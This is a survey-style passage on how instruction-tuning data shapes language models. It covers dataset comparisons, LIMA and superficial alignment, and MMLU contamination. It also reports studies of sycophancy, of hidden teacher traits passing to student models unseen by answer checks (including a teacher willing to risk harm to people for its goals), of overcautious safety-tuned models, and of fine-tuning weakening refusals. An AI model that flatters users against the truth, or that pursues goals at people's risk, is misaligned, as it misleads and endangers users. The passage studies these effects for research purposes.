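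Researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attributed it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the same system message as in training and in 13% with no system message, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

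*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that a student model can acquire its teacher's preference without LoRA. With 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired the preference strongly. A test on a small sample of a collection with millions of answers could therefore miss the effect. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

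A preference hidden in numbers would probably not transfer well from GPT-4 to the open models trained on OpenOrca, because they don't share a base model. Explanations in ordinary language might transfer more of it. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested something close to the OpenOrca method with label filtering. They trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept a risk of harm to people when that helps it reach a goal, and another copy to avoid the risk. Both copies then answered science and mathematics questions, partly from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, checking the MMLU-Pro questions against the official answer key and using another model to judge the rest. None of the questions involved harmful requests.

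They trained students with different base models on these answers and tested them on scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its goal and people's safety. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student trained on the cautious teacher's answers avoided harm in 59% of scenarios, compared with 31% for one trained on the other teacher's answers. For Granite, an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, the figures were 52% and 28%. The two Qwen2.5 students scored within two points of each other on new MMLU-Pro questions, so checking their answers would not have revealed the difference.

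Much of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens, often ordinary words, where the two teachers would have continued differently. Leaving those tokens out of the loss shrank the gap from 28 points to 20 for Qwen2.5 and from 23 to 10 for Granite. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and almost disappeared in Granite. The students also didn't differ consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests. Tang and Yen had deliberately pushed their teachers apart, so the difference between two ordinary teachers may be much smaller, but filtering by label wouldn't remove it.

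## Twelve datasets on one base model: what each kind of data teaches

The developers of these collections trained different base models and chose different tests, so their published scores don't show which data is better. In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared twelve datasets by training a separate copy of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each, with the same prompt format and two passes through the data. To keep the sizes similar, they sampled 100,000 examples from Flan 2022, which they call Flan V2, and another 100,000 from its chain-of-thought part.

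They also trained LLaMA on two mixtures. The "human" mixture combines Flan V2, chain of thought, and two sets that people wrote from scratch, Dolly and Open Assistant. The larger mixture adds ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca, whose answers come from language models. They named the models trained on this larger mixture Tülu.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval | Mean answer length |
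| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (LLaMA 13B) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 39 |
| Chain of thought | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 6.0 | 53 |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 3.2 | 31 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 58.1 | 213 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 70.5 | 358 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 35.0 | about 70 |
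| Larger mixture (Tülu) | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 56.5 | about 180 |

The scores are percentages. The GSM8K prompts contain eight worked examples and the BIG-Bench Hard prompts contain three, all with their reasoning, while the MMLU prompts contain none. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 open-ended requests, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. The last column gives the mean length of the answers in the training data, probably in tokens. For the mixtures, this mean is estimated by weighting each dataset by its number of conversations.

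No dataset is best at everything. Super-Natural Instructions raised the model's MMLU score from 42.3% to 49.7% but cut its BIG-Bench Hard score from 39.3% to 4.5%. Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score, slightly above ShareGPT's, but won only 3.2% of the open-ended comparisons, against 70.5% for ShareGPT.

The GSM8K scores come from a random 200 of the 1,319 test problems, so half a point is one problem, and that is the size of Open Assistant's apparent gain over the untuned model. The jump from 14.5% to 40.0% with chain-of-thought data is far too large to be chance, but that data includes GSM8K's own training problems.

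### Do short labels teach short answers?

An obvious explanation for the contrast is that a model trained on labels of a few words learns to write a few words and stop. On BIG-Bench Hard this would hurt most when the prompt calls for reasoning, because the model would stop before finishing it. Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark both ways, with worked examples that show reasoning and with examples that give only the answer. Here are the results for 13-billion-parameter models, ordered by the length of the training answers:

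| Training data | Mean answer length | Direct answer | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 24 | 37.9 | 33.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 29 | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 41.7 | 40.8 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 39 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 53 | 38.7 | 41.9 |
| Dolly | 91 | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 35.9 | 39.6 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 23.1 | 40.4 |

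The untuned model does slightly better with reasoning than without. After training on any of the four datasets with the shortest answers, it does worse with reasoning. Among the other eight datasets (four are not in the table), only Dolly and Code-Alpaca have this effect. So short answers seem to discourage reasoning, but the difference in scores is usually a few points.

Short answers can't explain the collapse with Super-Natural Instructions. Flan V2, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions all have shorter answers, and models trained on them still scored between 30% and 41% with reasoning. Flan V2 contains a little chain-of-thought data, which may have prevented the same collapse. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on Super-Natural Instructions also did badly when it only had to give the answer, which training on short answers should make easy.

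The 7-billion-parameter version fits the explanation better. With Super-Natural Instructions it scored 37.4% on direct answers, five points above its base model, and 3.3% with reasoning. Even here, short answers alone don't explain the low score, because the scoring program compares the whole response with the reference answer if it doesn't find the words "So the answer is". A model that skipped the reasoning and wrote only the correct option would still get the point. The model must often have written something else, perhaps the first step of an argument and then the end marker. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, so a model that guessed in the right format would score well above 4.5%, which makes the low score better evidence of unusable output than of lost reasoning ability.

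The model trained on ShareGPT showed the opposite pattern. It scored 40.4% with reasoning but only 23.1% when the examples in the prompt gave bare answers, 14 points below the untuned model. It presumably wrapped its answers in sentences, which were marked wrong under exact-match scoring.

TyDiQA, a reading test in several languages, shows the same pattern. The untuned model scored 43.2, and the three datasets with the longest answers lowered this by 10 to 20 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the datasets that lowered the score contain little multilingual text, so the model forgets other languages. But Open Assistant contains conversations in many languages, and training on it still lowered the score by 10 points. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference that the model gives),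 so extra words lower it even when the answer is correct. If the reference is "1969" and the model writes "It happened in 1969", recall is 1 but precision is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4.

Longer answers have an advantage on open-ended requests. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the AlpacaEval win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues then built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more different tokens, and its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's. Flan V2's 3.2% win rate still reflects a real weakness, since a five-word reply to a request for a travel plan is a bad reply, but the size of its gap with ShareGPT depends partly on GPT-4's tendency to favour long answers.

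The team also asked 18 researchers and students to judge answers to 332 requests. The judges found answers from a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture acceptable more often than those from the 7-billion-parameter Tülu, whereas GPT-4 gave the smaller model the higher win rate (48.6% against 43.4%). Style similarly misled crowd workers in the imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues.

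### A better mixture for Tülu 2

Ivison and colleagues revised the larger mixture later in 2023. They dropped Dolly, halved the Flan and chain-of-thought samples to 50,000 examples each, and added newer sets, mostly with answers from OpenAI models. The new mixture has 326,154 examples, a third fewer than the old one. They trained Llama 2 models on both and averaged eight tests:

| Parameters | Old mixture | New mixture | Relative gain | Gain without the toxicity test |
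| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 47.8 | 54.2 | 13% | 6% |
| 13 billion | 56.0 | 60.8 | 9% | 6% |
| 70 billion | 71.5 | 72.4 | 1% | 2% |

The team concludes that the quality of instruction data may matter less as models grow. The trend is less steep in the last column, which is calculated from their scores. About two-thirds of the gain at 7 billion parameters comes from the toxicity test. On the other seven tests, the new mixture helped the two smaller sizes equally and the largest size less.

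Ivison and colleagues attribute the fall in GSM8K scores to the cut in chain-of-thought data. The cut reduced both practice in writing out reasoning and the number of GSM8K's own training problems, and the loss of those problems seems to matter more here. BIG-Bench Hard also requires written-out reasoning, but its scores rose at two of the three model sizes with the new mixture. If the models had lost a general habit of reasoning, scores on both tests should have fallen. The evidence is thin, though, because the GSM8K fall at 70 billion parameters, from 74.5% to 73%, is a difference of three problems in a sample of 200.

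### New ability or a new format?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small amount of good data should be enough for instruction tuning. The team tested this with 1,000 examples. They took 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. The requests vary widely, but the answers share the style of a helpful assistant.

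"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. On 300 prompts, crowd workers preferred its answers to those of the same LLaMA trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and rated them as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. In a separate experiment at 7 billion parameters, more varied requests and better answers helped, while more examples of the same kind did little.

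LIMA is good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a style. It is weaker evidence about ability, because the team relied on preferences and their own reading of the answers. Models trained on Flan V2 and ShareGPT score nearly the same on MMLU but are 67 points apart in a preference test, so each kind of test can miss much of what the other measures.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers alone, with an empty prompt in place of each instruction. With win rates corrected for answer length, this model won 43.3% of comparisons against the same base model trained on LIMA's instructions and answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model won 2.4%. OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, gave almost the same result (43.7%).

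A further test suggests why this works. Hewitt and colleagues gave a model an instruction and two good answers, one of which belonged to a different instruction. Untuned Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The base model already matches answers to requests, but it gives other continuations, such as a second request, a higher probability than either answer. Training on answers of any kind makes the model more likely to answer, and its existing ability to match answers to requests makes the answer fit.

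They then trained models on a single narrow task and tested them on general requests:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python snippets | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model fine-tuned only on poems will write a reasonable recipe in prose. The chess model is the exception and answers almost everything with a chess game. The GSM8K model solves problems like those in GSM8K in that dataset's style and answers most other requests in ordinary text, though it tends to end with four hash signs and a number, as GSM8K's answers do.

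This suggests that short labels don't always teach a model to give short answers to other kinds of request. Training on a narrow dataset may not change how the model answers other requests because they look so different from those in the dataset. Flan covers so many kinds of task that a new request probably resembles something in it, and the model then answers in Flan's style. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

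Finally, the team did without training altogether. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token $w$ by one from three hand-written rules, and divided by a total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The rules make the end marker more likely as the answer grows, penalize repeated tokens, and raise or lower the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. If the base model gives the end marker a probability of 0.1 and the rules give it nine times the weight of every other token, the combined probability is 0.5. The base model combined with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons, but only 10.4% without the end-marker rule, so much of its success evidently came from ending its answers at a suitable point.

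All these win rates measure whether a model gives a sensible reply, which is a low standard. Wang and colleagues ran MMLU both with no examples and with five, which allows a stricter check. If tuning only teaches the format, an untuned model that sees five examples should score about as well as a tuned one.

| LLaMA | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, five examples | Tülu, no examples | Tülu, five examples |
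| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 31.5 | 33.8 | 44.8 | 47.1 |
| 13 billion | 42.3 | 46.4 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| 30 billion | 54.6 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| 65 billion | 58.7 | 63.3 | 59.2 | 60.8 |

At 65 billion parameters, the untuned model with five examples beats Tülu, whether or not Tülu gets the examples too. At 30 billion, five examples help about as much as tuning. At 7 billion, they close only 2 points of the 13-point gap, so tuning gave the small model something that examples could not. That may be new skill, or practice with four-option questions that a small model can't pick up from a prompt. Either way, the claim that tuning only teaches the format fits the large models better than the small ones.

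In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 37 of the original FLAN datasets. They then compared each tuned model across many tasks with its base model, which got worked examples in the prompt. Tasks that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. On the BIG-bench tasks, which were unlike the training data, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models couldn't solve from examples.

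A correlation like this doesn't show much by itself, since some tasks are harder for every model. The result about unsolved tasks is stronger evidence, but it covers only six BIG-bench tasks, and a task counts as solved when a model beats random guessing, so a model could improve greatly without solving anything new. The researchers conclude that pretraining data limits what tuned models can do and that fears about their abilities are overstated. Their experiments don't establish that conclusion for current models, because they used models of up to 13 billion parameters and trained mostly on short answers. They also left out long reasoning data, which greatly improved Guha and colleagues' Qwen model.

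Part of the dispute is about words. *Superficial* has no agreed meaning, and critics of the LIMA hypothesis had pointed out that scores often keep rising as tuning data grows. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

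$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training data, or a small set of extra weights. No one can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

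A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Grade-school mathematics can't fit in 545 bytes, so the model must have learned it in pretraining.

Higher scores took longer programs. One of about 150 kilobytes brought the same model to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the team's best score from the base version was 58.4%, with a 6.2-gigabyte program. After the developers' full post-training, the best score was 82.8%. That post-training included GSM8K's training data and much else besides instruction tuning, so the 24-point gain can't be credited to any one part of it. The gain is still hard to reconcile with the claim that training after pretraining only selects a format.

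According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dominant view is still that tuning mainly draws out pretrained ability. That view explains most of how the 2023 datasets changed larger models. It fits less well with small models' gains on MMLU, and worst with the results of training on long reasoning data aimed at one kind of problem.

### New wordings

A model that has learned to follow instructions should still follow them when they are worded differently. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* tests this with 319 new instructions that graduate students wrote for MMLU and a set of BIG-bench tasks. The questions stayed the same, so any change in score had to come from the instruction.

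| Model | Familiar wording | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 |

The average loss is 3.8 points, less than the "over five points" in the paper's text, and the losses are very uneven. Four of the five models lost less than a point on MMLU or gained slightly, while the smaller Alpaca model fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks with several categories. The models' internal representations of the new MMLU instructions were close to those of training instructions, while those of the new BIG-bench instructions were further away, which probably explains why scores fell less on MMLU.

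On seven BIG-bench datasets, they also gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 an instruction from its training data for a completely different task with the same kind of output. The model did better with this wrong but familiar instruction than with correct new ones. It seems to have used the instruction partly as a cue for the form of the answer and worked out the task from the question. The gap between familiar and new wordings didn't shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, but these are 2023 models, and current ones are far larger and train on much more varied requests.

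### When one kind of data undoes another

The mixtures in Wang and colleagues' study had the best average scores, but mixing reduced some of the gains from individual datasets. The model trained on ShareGPT alone had a 70.5% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 56.5% for the model trained on the mixture that contains ShareGPT. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, measured this kind of interference in 751 training runs, on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

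Their main set of training data comes from 110 research papers on how the brain controls movement. GPT-5-mini turned the papers into eight types of task, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, critiques of a study's methods and "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. Each run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen types, and left out the type under test. Because the source text was the same, differences between types came mostly from what the tasks asked. The researchers then fitted a simple model of accuracy on the left-out type:

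$$y = \mu + \sum_S \beta_S z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture contains type $S$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta_S$ is that type's effect, $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error.

The effect of one data type on another often differed from the effect in reverse. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9. Critiques hurt multi-hop accuracy the most, lowering it by 9 to 12 points at every Qwen size. Training on all seven other types raised multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. Dropping critiques and two other types raised it to 34% with the same number of examples.

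The number of types in a mixture is the sum of the $z_S$. If accuracy rises by one point with each added type, a general bonus for variety and an average benefit of one point per type predict the same scores, so we can't distinguish them with any amount of data of this form. The earlier finding that Flan 2022's MMLU scores rise log-linearly with more tasks therefore shows that the average added task helped, but some tasks may have hurt.

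Format may also account for part of the interference. The program marked an open-ended answer correct if its text was similar enough to GPT-5-mini's reference answer, so a habit learned from critiques could lower scores on multi-hop questions even when the content was right. When Siboni and Rostami looked only at single-sentence answers, the two largest gains from choosing a better mixture remained, but two others vanished or reversed. The models had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the same types of data might affect a base model differently. Mixtures chosen for one target scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the other tasks than the mixture of everything, so the method is more useful for a specialized model than for a general collection like Flan.

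## Agreement, bias and refusals: habits the data was not meant to teach

The comparisons so far measured skills and formats that developers wanted their models to learn. Instruction tuning can also change how a model treats a user's opinions, how it chooses between options, and how often it writes toxic text. The best-studied of these side effects is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want, even if it is wrong.

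### Agreement before and after tuning

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after tuning on Flan data. (Jason Wei, who led the FLAN paper, is a different researcher.) They used questions from Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022). In each prompt, the user gives a short biography that reveals an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a related multiple-choice question. The questions have no correct answer, and the score is the share of answers that match the user's view, over 1,000 questions per topic.

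After tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often. Agreement rose at every size, up to 540 billion parameters. When the team removed the biographies, the models had no strong preference for the options that would have matched the user's opinion, so the agreement came from the biographies.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contains nothing that teaches a model to tell an opinion from an instruction. This seems plausible for data built from benchmarks, because almost everything in a templated prompt helps determine the answer, and a model therefore gets little practice at ignoring part of it.

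They then tested questions that do have a correct answer, using 2,500 clearly false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the prompt included a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, all the models tended to switch to agreeing.

### A remedy built from the same kind of data

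To reduce the agreement, the team turned 17 public classification datasets into claims that are known to be true or false. Take an invented film review, "a dull, lifeless two hours", with the label "negative sentiment". A program turns it into the claim that the review is negative or the claim that it is not. It then makes up a user, such as a 69-year-old professor with a doctorate in linguistics, who agrees or disagrees with the claim and asks for the model's view. This gives four possible items:

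| Claim | User | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The review is negative | Agrees | Agree |
| The review is negative | Disagrees | Agree |
| The review is not negative | Agrees | Disagree |
| The review is not negative | Disagrees | Disagree |

A model that copies the user gets the first and last items right and the other two wrong. The program chooses the claim and the opinion at random, so copying scores 50%, the same as guessing. To do better, the model has to judge the review.

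This works only if the model can judge the review. Otherwise the correct answer seems to match the user's opinion at random, and the model may learn to answer at random. The team therefore removed the opinions from 100,000 items, asked each model about the bare claims, and dropped every item that the model got wrong. With this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model rejected almost all the false sums whatever the user said, but without it the model behaved erratically.

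The team trained Flan-PaLM for another 1,000 steps on a mix of five parts of this data to one part ordinary instruction data. On the opinion questions, agreement fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. The larger models now rejected nearly all the false sums, although the new data contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum, perhaps because it had passed the filter partly by guessing. Scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard hardly changed.

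The remedy is only partial. At 8 billion parameters, it lowered agreement on opinion questions by 8.8%. If this figure and the increase from tuning are both in percentage points, the remedy reversed about a third of that increase. The largest improvements came on the two tests whose prompts most resemble the new training data. The team tested only false sums, so a model that had learned to reject every sum would have got a perfect score. The model is unlikely to have learned this, because half the training claims were true.

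### Results on newer models

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) put questions from the same opinion sets to three open models at each stage of training. Preference training here means training on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The table gives the percentage of answers that agree with the user, where 50% is neutral.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
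| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Like Flan-PaLM, all three models agree more after instruction tuning, but the base models already agree far more often than chance. Most of SmolLM3's increase came in an intermediate stage before instruction tuning, and Olmo 3's largest increase came in a final stage of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers mixed in Flan late in the base model's training, so its first column may already include some effect of instruction data.

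Instruction tuning made more difference on requests for personal advice, where the base models gave sycophantic responses 41% to 53% of the time and the tuned models did so 75% to 84% of the time.

To see which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each training dataset activates it. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were instruction-tuning datasets. Datasets built around personas tended to score high. The team didn't retrain a model without those datasets, so this is a correlation. Language models that had already gone through preference training also wrote much of the instruction data, so preferences may have shaped it indirectly.

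Other teams disagree about whether base models are sycophantic at all. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report that base models generally give in much less than tuned ones. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace part of the disagreement to the way researchers count changed answers. They measure the lead of a model's own answer over the one the user suggests:

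$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2, a lead of 1.10. After the user speaks, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5. The lead has fallen to −0.51, so the answer flips, and the push was 1.61. A tuned model that starts at 0.95 and 0.01 has a lead of 4.55. The same push reduces it to 2.94, and the answer stays the same. Counting flips therefore makes the tuned model look independent, even though the push was equally large.

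Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models and found two separate habits. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt alongside the question. Every base model did this, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The released model ranked two kinds of suggestion in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 comparisons.

The second habit is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence ones. In Tülu 3 the habit was strongest right after instruction tuning and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

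Yang and colleagues found the opposite, with base models giving in to objections more often than their instruction-tuned versions. The two experiments may measure different things, though. Yang and colleagues used objections that included arguments and citations as well as plain expressions of doubt, and had another model grade free-form answers. Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters after a single objection.

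Tuning often makes models better at resisting pressure to agree with a wrong answer on factual questions. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) compared 23 base models with their tuned versions on questions the models could answer. Pressure towards a wrong answer flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the tuned models'. Tuning made six models less robust, and five of those had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The tuned versions had been through their developers' whole post-training, so the improvement can't be attributed to instruction data alone.

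The gain came mainly from a larger lead for the true answer, not from a smaller push. This would explain why tuning can make a model firmer about facts and more agreeable about opinions. On an opinion question the model starts with almost no lead, so even a small push decides the answer. The false sums show that a large lead isn't always enough. A mathematics professor may exert especially strong pressure, since an expert's argument was the most effective of the 13 manipulations De Marez and colleagues tried.

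### Biases that resemble human ones

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted three classic psychology experiments to language models. One offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The $4,000 option is worth slightly more on average. It is still worth more when both chances are multiplied by four, to 80% and 100%, but many people then switch to the certain $3,000, a pattern called the certainty effect.

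The decoy effect is a change in preference between two products when a third is added that is clearly worse than one of them. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, even though the conclusion is true.

For the first two effects, the bias score is the share of biased choices in the version meant to trigger the bias minus the share in a neutral version. For belief bias, it is how much more accurate the model is when believability points to the right answer than when the arguments use made-up words. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores match the human bias.

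| Bias | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoy favours the dearer product | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy favours the cheaper product | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Most scores rose, although the change in Flan-T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. Its decoy score was negative because the model already chose the more expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly raise the score.

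The base version of GPT-3 almost always picked the last option in the decoy test, whatever the products were. If a model's answers don't depend on the content, the decoy can't change them, so a bias score near zero doesn't show that a base model reasons well. Tuning may raise bias scores partly by making the model's answers depend on the question.

Itzhak and colleagues could not say what in the data caused the rise, because each tuned model had different training data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky later trained both T5 and OLMo on each of two datasets, a 350,000-example sample of Flan and the Tülu 2 mixture. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases.

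They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. For models with the same training data the average was 1.24, and for models with different training data it was 1.28. The base model therefore mattered more, but the difference between its two averages is only about 12%. Most T5 models stayed positive and most OLMo models stayed negative after the swap on two biases where the original tuned models had gone in opposite directions.

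T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so pretraining data may not be the whole explanation. The team found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models, which are more alike, but other people had trained those models, using less consistent methods. The two studies are compatible if tuning brings out biases whose direction depends mostly on the base model.

### Toxic text and refusals

Toxicity can depend heavily on the tuning data, at least in small models. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the old Tülu mixture with the new one, the share of toxic outputs on the ToxiGen test fell from 39.9% to 7.0% at 7 billion parameters and from 18.7% to 1.7% at 13 billion. At 70 billion, the share was 0.0% with the old mixture and 0.5% with the new one. The old mixture contains ShareGPT, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT alone produced 12.6% toxic outputs, so ShareGPT alone can't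 explain the 39.9%. Several datasets changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change reduced the toxicity.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can also weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this effect, and Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) confirmed it on newer models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

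Side effects like these could come from the questions in the data, the style of the answers, or a lack of safety examples, and few studies change only one of the three. The sycophancy remedy comes closest to isolating the effect of the questions, because it keeps Flan's short, lettered answers and adds prompts in which the user's opinion is irrelevant.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives evidence that answers can teach sycophancy even when the prompts are neutral. Depending on the teacher model, the student could become more likely to drop a correct MMLU answer when challenged. That experiment used preference training, so instruction tuning might have a weaker effect. However, Tang and Yen's experiment with cautious and reckless teachers suggests that ordinary training on answers can also pass on a teacher's habits.

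*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that adding a small set of safety examples to instruction data made models much safer, while adding too many made them overcautious. But a lack of safety examples can't fully explain why instruction tuning sometimes weakens refusals. Cao and colleagues found that general instruction sets often weakened refusals, while sets of mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not, even though those sets don't teach refusal either.

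## MMLU: leaked questions, reworded questions and practice on the format

Many comparisons between collections rely on MMLU scores, which mean little if some models have already seen the questions. Researchers have measured how much a model gains from training on exact copies of the questions, reworded copies and other multiple-choice exams. In ordinary models, practice on the format seems to matter more than copied questions.

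### A test without its own training set

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU from practice questions for exams such as the one that licenses US doctors, material from undergraduate courses, and questions written for readers of Oxford University Press books. They set aside five questions per subject as worked examples for prompts and 1,540 for choosing settings, which left about 14,000 for the test. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the team estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score about 89.8%.

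The MMLU team provided no large training set because they wanted to measure what a model had learned from reading. Fewer than 5,000 practice questions exist for the US multistate bar exam, for example, and the team doubted that anyone could learn the law from a few practice tests. When they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on about 2,000 extra law questions, it scored only 32.8% on MMLU's professional law section.

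The copy of MMLU on Hugging Face has an "auxiliary" training split. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this split combines the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, about 100,000 questions and 30 million tokens. A developer who trains on "MMLU's training split" is therefore giving the model a lot of practice on questions similar to MMLU's, but not on MMLU's own questions.

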